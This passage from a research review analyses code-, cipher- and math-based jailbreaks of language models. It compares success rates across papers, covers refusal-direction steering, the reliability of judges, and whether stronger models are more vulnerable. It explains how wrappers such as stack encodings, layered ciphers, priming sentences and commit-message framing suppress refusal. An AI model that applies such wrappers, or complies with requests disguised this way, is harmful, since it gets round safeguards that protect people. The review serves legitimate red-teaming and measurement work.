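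A more independent test would derive the refusal direction from ordinary requests and then measure wrapped requests against it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction, also by taking a difference between averages. Removing it from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

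Epifantsev and colleagues followed this approach with their multiple-choice questions, measuring cosine similarity to a refusal direction taken from a separate set of prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, open questions that the model usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored under 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The drop could not have come from how the direction was defined. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so a low score on one direction does not rule out a signal on another.

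Liang and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations while it responds. For this they used the difference between refused and successful prompts:

```
v = (μ_refused − μ_successful) / ‖μ_refused − μ_successful‖
new activation = old activation + α·v
```

The text describes v as pointing from refusal towards a successful jailbreak, but under the formula it points the other way. Adding v with a positive strength α should therefore make refusal more likely, and prompts that had previously succeeded were indeed refused more often as α increased, especially when the researchers steered near layer 16. They also report that steering made the model answer prompts it had refused. That would need the opposite sign, but the text describes the conditions as the same.

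The reported steering results don't include a comparison with random vectors, which matters because disrupting a model's activations can itself change whether it refuses. Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model with eight random vectors, each as long as their real one. Five had no effect on 58 refused requests, but one turned 53 of the refusals into some other kind of reply. In Kwon's experiments with supplied openings, replacing an activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmless prompts restored refusal every time, apparently because it disrupted the continuation. The steady effect of α and the concentration near layer 16 make it less likely that disruption alone explains CodeMimicry's results, but they don't rule it out.

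Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 70B using 27 refused prompts. They found the same pattern, with steering most effective near layer 40. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to Llama 3 8B. The repeat used the same definitions, so it doesn't answer the objections to them.

In all five of Chen and colleagues' models, removing explicit words from an ordinary request brought its activations closer to those of harmless prompts, but turning the request into a specification moved them further away. This is compatible with the finding that successful prompts resemble harmless code, because that finding compares scores and this one compares overall distances. In the example with two numbers, a group of successful prompts at (2, 9) would have a score of 2, near the harmless code's score of 1, yet be further from it overall than the refused prompts are. An attack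 may only need to avoid the part of the activations that leads to refusal, without making the request look harmless in every respect.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Distance and the completion habit are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because adding code to a prompt usually increases both. They make opposite predictions about rare programming languages, which should be further from refusal training but which the model should also have practised less. The GPT-4 results with Go support distance, while the number of tries that CodeMimicry needed weakly supports the completion habit.

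Distance can't easily explain the results in which the request stays readable and only the task changes. CodeAttack's string encoding became more effective when the model had a function to write, even though that function had nothing to decode, and the demand for a single letter suppressed refusal of plain questions. These cases suggest that the task competes with refusal. But a habit of completing code can't explain everything either, because LogiBreak's short formulas contain no program to finish and still succeeded far more often than plain requests with the same accompanying instruction. Distance and competition probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the wrapper.

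The attention explanation is compatible with the other two, since either an unfamiliar format or a demanding task could reduce the influence of the harmful words. Finding that their influence fell therefore wouldn't show which was responsible.

The recognition explanation depends on what counts as recognition. CodeChameleon's results rule out the version in which the model never works out what the request says, since Llama 2 usually wrote out its meaning and often answered anyway. A model might still understand a wrapped request without registering it as harmful. CodeMimicry's activations are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the model had registered the harm and the task had then kept it from refusing. Kwon's probe could distinguish the two cases because it separates a signal of harm from the decision to refuse. In an exploratory test on small models, role-play left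 that signal in place, while heavy encodings such as Base64, which the models couldn't decode, removed it. The details varied between models. Code wrappers, which a capable model can read, could either preserve the signal or remove it.

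## What the success rates measure

In its own paper, CodeAttack succeeded 81% of the time against the November 2023 version of GPT-4. In the BreakFun paper, its best encoding averaged 56% on newer models, and in the CodeMimicry paper it averaged 28%. Some models have probably learned to resist it over time, but the three papers also used different requests, judges and versions of the attack, and each of these can change a success rate by tens of points.

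### Rules for success

Most of the papers report an "attack success rate", but they apply different rules:

| Attack or study | Judge | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | GPT-4 | A high enough score, from 1 to 5, for violating OpenAI's policy |
| CodeChameleon | GPT-4 | No refusal, and content that goes against OpenAI's policy |
| QueryAttack | GPT-4 | A score of 5 out of 5 |
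| EquaCode | GPT-4 | A score of 10 out of 10 |
| CodeMimicry | GPT-5-chat | A score of 10 out of 10 |
| MathPrompt | HarmBench's classifier | A "yes" from the classifier |
| Comparison of six mathematical encodings | GPT-5-nano | A label of "harmful" |
| BreakFun | A language model and three human experts | No refusal, and details specific enough to use |

Suppose a model answers the bread request with "mix the ingredients and bake until done". If bread were a forbidden subject, a judge looking for policy violations might well count this answer as a success. BreakFun's rule would not, because nobody could bake a loaf from it. The oldest method searches the answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would count this one as a success because it contains none.

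The papers also allow attacks different numbers of tries per request. CodeAttack's figures are for one try with a fixed encoding, and CodeMimicry's are for up to five. *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that reverses the letters or words of a request and needs only one query. But the paper used six versions of the prompt for the eight models it tested, and the query count leaves out the work of finding a good version for each model.

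### The same answers under different judges

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges on a fixed set of answers. They ran 11 jailbreaks, including CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, on GPT-4o mini and discarded the obvious refusals. People then labelled 330 of the remaining answers. An answer counted as a success only if it addressed the original request and answered it completely. By this standard, 73 of the 330 answers (22%) were successes.

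The table shows the success rate each judge would have reported for these answers, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Judge | Success rate | Share of real successes it found | Share of its successes that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 0% | 0% | – |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 26% | 69% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% | 93% |
| HarmBench, prompted judge | 34% | 81% | 53% |
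| CodeAttack's judge | 35% | 73% | 46% |
| HarmBench, trained classifier | 35% | 85% | 53% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 99% | 24% |

The success rates range from 0% to 92% for the same answers. JailbreakRadar, a jailbreak benchmark, tends to count any answer that goes along with the request as a success, even if it doesn't deliver what was asked. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, checks for a fixed list of harms and found none of the 73 successes. HarmBench's classifier and CodeAttack's judge would have reported almost the same rate, but about half of the successes they counted were failures by the human standard.

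Some of this disagreement is about definitions. An incomplete set of harmful instructions can violate a company's policy without fully answering the request, so a judge that checks for policy violations may be correct by its own standard. The comparison also changed some of the judges, since Huang and colleagues ran most of them on GPT-4o mini. Ren and colleagues had used GPT-4 on answers with the code removed, and that setup had agreed closely with human judgments. The new set is also harder because it leaves out the refusals that almost any judge gets right.

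StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to stop counting empty answers as jailbreaks. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the judge considers whether the model refused and how convincing and specific the answer is. In their test, the judge was too strict and missed about three-quarters of the successful jailbreaks. When they replaced GPT-4o mini with the much stronger GPT-5.1 as the judge, it correctly identified none of them. They suggest that a more capable model applies a strict rule more strictly.

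JailMeter splits an answer into pieces and keeps those relevant to the original request. It refines this selection over several rounds, and a final step judges only what remains. The final step alone agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, and the full procedure agreed 97% of the time. The test somewhat favors JailMeter, since the same researchers designed the tool and wrote the labeling rule. Its accuracy was 91% or 92% when GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o mini.

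Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare judges. The Llama Guard method judged 78% of the answers in this set correctly because it called every one a failure. For CodeMimicry, Liang and colleagues compared six judges with four human experts on 300 answers and chose GPT-5-chat, which agreed with the experts about 90% of the time. StrongREJECT agreed 84% of the time and a list of refusal phrases 56%. These agreement rates don't show whether a judge tends to count too many successes or too few, which matters most for an attack success rate.

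### Answers that only look like successes

Some failures caused by wrappers are easy to mistake for successes. One is drift, in which the model answers a somewhat different request from the original. The meaning may change when a helper model writes the wrapper or when the target model reads it. A request for a bread recipe could turn into a question about the history of baking, which the model would answer willingly and in detail. Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, typically those that restate, split up or repeatedly rewrite a request, had much lower success rates in their tests than in the original papers. They attribute many of the false successes to drift. A judge can catch drift only by comparing the answer with the unwrapped request.

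A model can also fill in the whole template without providing anything useful. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a CodeChameleon prompt requests a hateful book. The model recovers the request correctly and completes both lists in the program, but the entries are steps such as making an outline, drafting the chapters and correcting the grammar, which would suit almost any book. The answer contains none of the book's text.

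Liang and colleagues extracted the Python programs from CodeMimicry's successful answers and found that 97% ran without errors. This shows that little of the code was garbled, but not that the content was useful, because a program that prints "follow the recipe" also runs without errors. The study still relies on a judge, GPT-5-chat, to assess usefulness.

A third kind of false success occurs when the model substitutes a harmless task, as some models did under CodeAttack and BreakFun. The answer contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword search counts it as a success. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas classify such answers as indirect refusals. That seems right for an attack success rate, although a model that misunderstood the request can give much the same answer.

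The code around an answer can also make a judge miss a successful attack, as happened when GPT-3.5 judged its own CodeAttack answers. Judging whole programs may therefore underestimate a wrapper's success rate, while checking only for refusals overestimates it.

### CodeAttack on newer models

The 56% in the BreakFun paper is the average success rate of CodeAttack's stack encoding on 12 models, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests and BreakFun's stricter rule for counting a success. The stack encoding averaged 76% on the five models tested through an API, close to the 78% in the original CodeAttack paper, but only 41% on the seven open-weight models, which have 20 billion parameters or fewer.

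The success rate on the small models may be low partly because they fail to understand the encoded requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 12% of the requests encoded in a stack but 34% of those in a queue, and Ren and colleagues had seen a similar drop on Llama 2 7B. This explanation is less likely for GPT-OSS 20B, which resisted all three encodings but nearly always completed BreakFun's more elaborate prompt, so it could presumably read a sentence in a Python string.

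The 28% success rate for CodeAttack in the CodeMimicry paper is an average over eight larger models, using 50 AdvBench requests and counting only responses that GPT-5-chat, as judge, scored 10. The strict judge can't be the whole reason for the low figure, because CodeChameleon did much better with the same judge and requests. On GPT-5-chat, CodeAttack succeeded 6% of the time and CodeChameleon 94%, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the rates were 4% and 70%. Something about CodeAttack itself, or how the researchers ran it, must have made it less effective.

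The encoding may explain the difference between the two papers' success rates. Liang and colleagues give a single CodeAttack figure for each model and don't break it down by string, queue and stack. They report 34% for GPT-4.1, while the BreakFun paper reports 30% with a string, 36% with a queue and 77% with a stack for GPT-4.1 mini. The pattern is similar for Google's models. Liang and colleagues report 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the BreakFun paper reports 28%, 28% and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If Liang and colleagues' figures come from a string or a queue, the two papers agree fairly well, though this is a guess based on models that are related but not identical.

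Neither paper tested any of CodeAttack's eight original models. To measure how much of the decline comes from better models, someone would have to run the same prompts on old and new models and have one judge score all the answers. Several of the old models are now retired, but their saved answers could at least be judged again.

### CodeChameleon and the copied figures

Liu and colleagues re-tested CodeChameleon on models close to those Lv and colleagues used in the original paper. They ran the 520 AdvBench requests on eight models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 84.6%, compared with 84.8% in the original paper. On GPT-4 Turbo it was 92.6%, compared with 86.6% in the original paper for the November 2023 preview of that model. These results agree fairly well, given that the requests and the judge's instructions differed.

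The results were very different on other models, with success rates of 92.7% on GPT-4o, 51.5% on GPT-4o mini, 20.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.6% on Llama 3.1 405B. One team produced all these figures with the same requests and judge, so most of the spread must come from the models or the services that hosted them. None of the other 14 rival attacks in the paper exceeded 4% on Llama 3.1 405B, so the near-zero result isn't unique to CodeChameleon. In the CodeMimicry paper, the success rate on the smaller Llama 3.1 70B was 48%.

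The EquaCode paper also reports success rates for CodeChameleon of 0.6% on Llama 3.1 405B and 92.6% on GPT-4 Turbo. Liang and colleagues took these figures from the FlipAttack paper rather than measuring them again, so the match between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

Copied results can also be inconsistent. DRA is an attack that hides a request in a longer prompt and has the model reconstruct it. The EquaCode paper reports an average success rate of 71% for DRA on six models, but the figures in the conference version of the FlipAttack paper average 18% on the same six. All the other copied rows match. The difference may come from an earlier version of the paper or a different implementation of DRA.

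Liu and colleagues also scored every attack by searching for refusal phrases, but the table of those keyword results probably has its GPT-4 and GPT-4o columns swapped. This would exaggerate the judge's effect on CodeChameleon's success rates. As printed, its rate on GPT-4 is 22% by GPT-4's judgment and 84% by keywords, while on GPT-4o it is 93% and 24%. Swapping the keyword columns back shrinks these differences to 2 and 8 points. Several unrelated attacks show the same reversal, and the swap removes most of it. Results from elsewhere also fit the table based on GPT-4's judgments, including the 94% that CodeChameleon reached on GPT-4o in the CodeMimicry paper.

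The scoring rule affects the success rates even in the columns that are not in doubt. On Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, Base64 requests had a success rate of 84% by keywords and 2% by GPT-4's judgment. The model rarely refused them but also rarely gave a harmful answer, perhaps because it couldn't read them. On the same model, keywords undercounted CodeChameleon's successes, giving a rate of 59% compared with 88% by GPT-4's judgment. This can happen when a harmful answer contains words from the refusal list. The list in the CodeMimicry paper, for instance, includes "never" and "cannot", which could appear in ordinary instructions.

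Implementation choices can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of judge. Huang and colleagues print an example of CodeChameleon that uses reverse order, the least effective of the attack's four rules on Llama 2. A re-run using only that rule would underestimate the attack's success rate, even with a good judge.

### EquaCode's averages

EquaCode's reported success rate can vary within a single paper. Liang and colleagues give eight averages for it and don't clearly state which models some of them cover. Readers can match most of the averages to a set of models by recalculating them from the tables.

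| Average | Models |
|---|---|
| 78.98% | The six in the main table: five GPT models and Llama 3.1 405B |
| 91.19% | The five GPT models in that table |
| 98.99% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-3 |
| 86.98% | The six main models and these four |
| 87.33% | Six models in the test of separate components, on 50 requests |
| 97.62% | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-3, two of them without individual results |
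| 84.95% | Probably all 12 models in the experiment, two of them without full results |
| 92.78% | Described as the GPT series, but it doesn't match the table |

The 84.95% figure would be correct if EquaCode averaged about 75% on the two missing models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. That is plausible, since it reached 70% on Llama 3.1 70B in the smaller test. The 92.78% figure is harder to explain. The introduction gives it for the GPT series and gives 91.19% for GPT-4 alone, but the abstract gives 91.19% for the whole series, and the table supports the abstract.

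EquaCode's average success rate rose from 78.98% on all 520 requests to 87.33% on a subset of 50, almost entirely because the smaller test replaced one resistant model. It used Llama 3.1 70B instead of Llama 3.1 405B, on which EquaCode succeeded 18% of the time. On the five GPT models, the average barely changed, from 91.2% to 90.8%.

The choice of requests can affect the success rate just as much. When the same group re-ran EquaCode against GPT-5-chat for the CodeMimicry paper, using the same judge for both sets of requests, it succeeded on 84% of 50 AdvBench requests but only four of 70 HarmBench requests (6%). Its success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, at 84% and 81%, so the HarmBench requests weren't harder for the attack in general. With the same change of requests, CodeChameleon's average over eight models fell from 85% to 71%, while CodeAttack's rate on GPT-5-chat rose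 from 6% to 17%.

Success rates are safer to compare within one paper than across papers, because the attacks are tested on the same models and requests and scored by the same judge. The comparison is still fair only if the researchers ran their rivals' attacks as carefully as their own.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A judge can confirm that an answer is complete without knowing whether it is correct. A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax, because the model has to decode a request or keep up a pretence while working on the question. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss at Anthropic using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need a judge to assess harm.

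The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the others used techniques such as role-play and prompt injection. Many came from people who had attacked Anthropic's own safeguards. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each jailbreak and kept the best result, to avoid underestimating what an attacker could get.

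They measured the tax mainly as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% loses 15 percentage points, or a quarter of its accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Claude Opus 4.6 with the maximum amount of thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

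The difference seems to arise mainly because stronger models are better at decoding disguised prompts. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding a cipher and answering correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. With jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, and so need no decoding, every model above Haiku lost less than 10% of its accuracy. Extra thinking reduced the loss further.

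A model that can read the disguised request still loses some performance. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where step-by-step reasoning helps a lot, and 12.0% on biology questions that mainly test recall. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce performance more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the disguise takes up some of the model's capacity to reason about the question, and that small errors then build up over several steps. They did not test this directly, and five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern. In a preliminary test on a longer task that required the model to act as an agent, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

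These averages mostly reflect ciphers, so they can't be applied directly to wrappers such as CodeMimicry, which leave the request in readable English. If decoding accounts for most of the tax, readable wrappers should reduce a capable model's performance only slightly. Answering a multiple-choice question is also easier than writing out a long procedure without mistakes, and a wrapper that asks for a program or a proof adds more work.

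## Are stronger coding models more vulnerable?

A code wrapper only works on a model that can read it, so models may become easier to attack as they get better at programming and mathematics. The result most often cited in support comes from the CodeAttack paper. With the string encoding, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on Code Llama 70B and 40% on Llama 2 70B, the general model that Meta trained further on code to make Code Llama.

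Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that fine-tuning a model for a domain can make it less safe in that domain. But the two models were much closer with the other encodings, at 93% and 90% for queues, and 82% and 70% for stacks.

### Code Llama and its relatives

Attacks succeed more often on Code Llama than on Llama 2, and the gap is largest with the string encoding, which leaves the request as an ordinary sentence. If Code Llama were more vulnerable because it reads code better, the gap should be largest with the encoding that is hardest to read. Most of the extra successes probably came from requests that Llama 2 understood and declined but Code Llama answered.

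The extra training on code may have strengthened Code Llama's tendency to complete programs, as Ren and colleagues suspected, or Meta may have given the two models different safety training, which would explain the gap equally well. The paper doesn't describe either model's safety training, and its control test with plain requests covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the same paper, CipherChat succeeded on 4% of requests to Code Llama and none to Llama 2 70B. Code Llama evidently hadn't become willing to answer everything, although one other attack is limited evidence. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one with extra code training, after identical safety training.

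The same results allow three other comparisons between a weaker and a stronger model. Ren and colleagues count Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant among the models with weaker code understanding. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the weaker model to the stronger one.

| Weaker and stronger model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, Code Llama 70B | +53 | +3 | +12 |
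| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B | +7 | +2 | +16 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | −82 | −60 | −3 |
| Claude Instant, Claude 2 | −65 | −51 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2 were far less vulnerable than the weaker models in their families to the string and queue versions of the attack. Only the stack version made them about as vulnerable as those models. The Code Llama result is real, but it comes from one of four model pairs, and the two commercial families show the opposite trend.

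### Three chances that multiply

The comparisons are easier to understand if one splits the success rate into three parts. For an attack to succeed, the model has to work out what the request is, not refuse it, and then give an answer that is of some use:

```
P(success) = P(recovers the request)
           × P(doesn't refuse, given that it recovered the request)
           × P(gives a useful answer, given that it didn't refuse)
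```

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps went the attacker's way, which is why they can simply be multiplied. Here are three imaginary models with invented figures:

| Model | Recovers the request | Doesn't refuse | Useful answer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The weak model refuses least often but is hard to attack, because it rarely interprets the request correctly and its answers are poor. Even if it never refused, the attack would succeed only 20% of the time. The mid-strength model refuses slightly more often but is still three times as vulnerable as the weak one. The strong model interprets almost every request correctly, and only its refusals keep the attack's success rate low.

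Better coding skill should raise the first and third chances. The second depends largely on safety training, which may not keep up. If the strong model refused 30% of the requests it understood, as the middling model does, the attack would succeed 66% of the time. It would have to refuse about 46% of them to be no more vulnerable than the middling model.

Risk can therefore rise or fall with ability, or rise and then fall. Published success rates usually give only the product, so two models with the same rate may have very different weaknesses. The split is also a simplification, since a model can recover part of a request and answer that part.

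### Being able to read the request

CodeAttack's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 34 percentage points lower with a stack than with a queue, compared with a 20-point drop on the larger Llama 2 70B. The smaller model apparently had trouble reading the stack, so a better grasp of stacks would have made it easier to attack.

CodeChameleon provides similar evidence, since its attack succeeded least often on the two Vicuna models. Lv and colleagues cited earlier work that ranked Vicuna below the Llama 2 and GPT models at code, and concluded that models with better coding skills are more susceptible. This is a reasonable reading. Vicuna offered little resistance to attacks in ordinary language, so most of CodeChameleon's failures on it probably came from misunderstandings or poor answers. CipherChat's success rate rose from 41% on the 7B Vicuna model to 83% on the 13B model, which also suggests that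 poor understanding limited the attacks.

Most wrapper papers don't measure how often each model understands the request, but some cipher studies do. They are only a parallel, because their prompts contain no program to complete, but the decoding problem is much the same. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded both decoding and attack success for four models on 50 AdvBench requests.

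One cipher replaces some words with unrelated ones and lists the replacements. "Bake bread" might become "paint fences", with a note that "paint" stands for "bake" and "fences" for "bread". A harder version then reverses the letters of each word in the sentence.

| Model | Substitution: decoded | Substitution: success | With reversal: decoded | With reversal: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |
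| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

All four models could usually decode the simple substitution, and GPT-4o was the safest. Handa and colleagues observed that when two models decode a cipher about equally well, the bigger one tends to be safer. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, so ranking them by size relies partly on common estimates. With the second layer, only GPT-4o could still read the request reliably, and it went from the least vulnerable model to the most vulnerable.

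GPT-4o decoded slightly fewer requests after the reversal, so better understanding can't explain why its rate nearly doubled. The reversal must have made it less likely to refuse the requests it decoded. The other models may also have become less likely to refuse, but they could no longer decode enough requests for this to raise their rates.

The Llama figures are less informative. An attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 46% of the time even though the model never fully decoded the request. Handa and colleagues found that models sometimes understood a partly decoded sentence. They had also added a "priming sentence" to each request to push the model towards an unsafe answer. In a baseline with priming but no cipher, the success rate was 66% on Llama 3.1 8B and 48% on the 70B model, but 8% on Gemini and zero on GPT-4o, so the layered cipher added nothing on the Llama models.

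In a separate test, Handa and colleagues replaced the letters of harmless sentences with random characters before encoding them, and the decoding rate fell by about 23 percentage points on average. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash had apparently been using their knowledge of English to guess the parts they couldn't work out. Llama 2 did something similar with CodeChameleon's scrambled sentences. A model's skill with language may therefore help it recover a wrapped request as much as its skill with code does.

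Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, tested the same kind of word substitution on eight models and read the replies to judge whether each model had understood. When the whole request came in one message, GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the requests, while Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B each understood 93.5%. In both the Claude 3 and Llama 3 families, larger models understood more requests. Newer models did not always understand more, since GPT-4o understood 52% and the older GPT-4 understood 77%. Each model received only a few dozen requests.

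Attacks in a single message succeeded 21% of the time overall and 29% of the time when the model understood the request. The difference was larger when the prompt asked for a reply in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet:

| Form of the reply | Success, all requests | Success, understood requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 22% | 23% |
| Caesar cipher | 20% | 39% |

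Asking for a cipher makes no difference to the overall rates, and the second column suggests that this is because two effects cancel out. Models seem less likely to refuse when they reply in cipher, but they also lose track of the task more often. A more capable model that kept track of the task would still be less likely to refuse, so asking for a cipher would help the attacker.

Gibbs and colleagues counted every refusal as a sign of understanding. This is usually fair, but a model might also refuse an encoded message it doesn't understand because the message looks suspicious. Their measure therefore doesn't completely separate understanding from refusal.

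### The same model with and without reasoning

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of ability, because they differ in too many other ways. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, came closer to isolating it by testing a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on and off. They encoded harmful requests with one to six ciphers in sequence, which the model had to undo one by one.

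The model could recover a smaller share of requests with each added cipher, whether reasoning was on or off. The attack success rate peaked at two ciphers without reasoning and at three with reasoning, where it exceeded 65%. With two or more ciphers, the attack always succeeded more often when reasoning was on.

Attack success rises and then falls, as in the invented figures, but here the puzzle gets harder while the model stays the same. More layers seem to make refusal less likely until the model can no longer decode the request, and reasoning lets it decode more layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a request uses only one cipher, reasoning may help the model resist the attack.

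This would fit o1's better resistance to QueryAttack, whose queries are easy to translate. When the encoding is difficult, the attack is possible only if the model uses its reasoning to decode the request. Repeating the experiment with a wrapper of intermediate difficulty, such as CodeAttack's stack, would be useful.

### Larger models in the same family

CodeChameleon's success rate on Llama 2 fell as the model got larger. Averaged over all four scrambling rules, it was about 77% on the 7B model, 74% on the 13B and 63% on the 70B. Reversing the words, the simplest rule, showed the largest drop, about 25 points.

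The larger models did not misunderstand more often. With reversed words, the three sizes of Llama 2 recovered the meaning of 89%, 87% and 90% of the requests. The fall in success must therefore have come mainly from more refusals or less harmful answers. Lv and colleagues' conclusion that better coders are more susceptible holds for Llama 2 compared with Vicuna, but not across the sizes of Llama 2.

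Like CodeChameleon, the stack version of CodeAttack reverses the words of the request, but it worked better on the largest Llama 2 model than on the smallest. This is most likely because CodeChameleon supplies code to undo the reversal, while CodeAttack leaves that to the model, and the larger model does it better. Whether a larger model is more vulnerable can therefore depend on how much of the decoding the prompt leaves to it.

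When the attacker could use any language, QueryAttack worked slightly better on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B model. Zou and colleagues suggest that bigger models may be at greater risk because they understand unfamiliar languages better. Their figures give this some support. The 70B model refused slightly more often, but only 3% of requests to it led to neither a refusal nor a fully harmful answer, compared with about 8% for the 8B model. On three smaller Llama 3.2 models, success rates were between 82% and 95%, with no sign that size offered protection.

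MathPrompt showed no consistent pattern either. Bethany and colleagues tested several models from each of three companies:

| Family | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Haiku 88%, Sonnet 76%, Opus 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash 66%, Pro 74% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (June 2023) 67%, GPT-4 Turbo 68%, GPT-4o mini 78%, GPT-4o 85% |

Bethany and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's vulnerability and its size or capability. The largest Claude 3 model was the safest, but the larger Gemini model was the more vulnerable. Newer OpenAI models did worse than older ones, and size alone didn't explain this, since the small GPT-4o mini did worse than GPT-4 Turbo.

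GPT-4o wrote all the mathematical problems, which could have raised its own rate because a model may find its own phrasing easier to interpret. The researchers didn't test this with a different helper model.

### Newer generations

Companies change both a model's abilities and its safety training between generations. In QueryAttack's tests of OpenAI models, for example, the attack succeeded on 82% of 50 requests with GPT-3.5, 92% of the same requests with the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and 50% with o1. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is only five requests and may be chance, but the drop from GPT-4 to o1 is too large to be chance.

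The success rate also fell between two Llama models of the same size. QueryAttack succeeded 93% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B but 74% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, a later release. Zou and colleagues discuss the smaller increase from 8B to 70B but don't comment on this drop. The drop suggests that changes in training can matter more than size.

The May 2026 comparison of mathematical encodings covers more recent models. The figures below are averages over the three encodings in which a helper model wrote a full mathematical problem. Zhang and colleagues report the results for each encoding, from which these averages are calculated, but not the averages themselves.

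| Model | HarmBench, encoded | HarmBench, plain | JailbreakBench, encoded | JailbreakBench, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 13% | 63% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23% | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 3% | 42% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 16% | 67% | 11% |

The GPT-5 models were much more robust than GPT-4o mini, especially on HarmBench. On JailbreakBench the improvement was smaller, and the set theory encoding still succeeded on 52% of the requests to GPT-5. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had almost the same averages, so the improvement seems to have come with the new generation rather than a larger model.

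Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from a filter outside the model. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's API blocked some prompts about biology and other hazardous subjects before they reached GPT-5. They don't mention such a filter for GPT-5 mini, which did about as well, so the filter probably isn't the main reason for the improvement over GPT-4o mini. But without it, GPT-5 might have been somewhat more vulnerable than GPT-5 mini.

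Google's newer model showed no such improvement. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0 Flash on HarmBench and slightly less on JailbreakBench, and it also answered more of the plain requests. The two companies' models should have moved in the same direction if mathematical ability alone determined vulnerability, so the difference more likely reflects choices about safety training and filtering.

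Better resistance to mathematical jailbreaks also doesn't guarantee resistance to code-based ones. With retries, CodeMimicry got harmful answers from GPT-5-chat to nearly all of its AdvBench requests, though GPT-5-chat is a different model from the GPT-5 compared here. The newest models in these generational comparisons are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the figures don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would respond.

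The MLCommons benchmark is more recent, though it combines wrappers with other jailbreaks. The smaller systems it tested fared worse under attack than most of the larger ones, so larger systems aren't necessarily more vulnerable.

### Models specialized for code

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models built for programming were harder to attack with a method called CodeJailbreaker, despite the high success rates of attacks on Code Llama. CodeJailbreaker asks for malicious software by placing the harmful description in a commit message, the note that programmers attach to a change in their code. The instruction itself only asks the model to make the described change.

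In this study, unlike with most of the wrappers, the harmful answer is a program. The study still tests whether code models are more likely than general ones to comply with a harmful request that looks like normal programming work. It compared five general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, with two code models, Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it measured how often each model attempted the task and how often the code did what the attacker had described.

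| Task | Attempted, general | Attempted, code | Matching code, general | Matching code, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | 88% | 57% | 77% | 35% |
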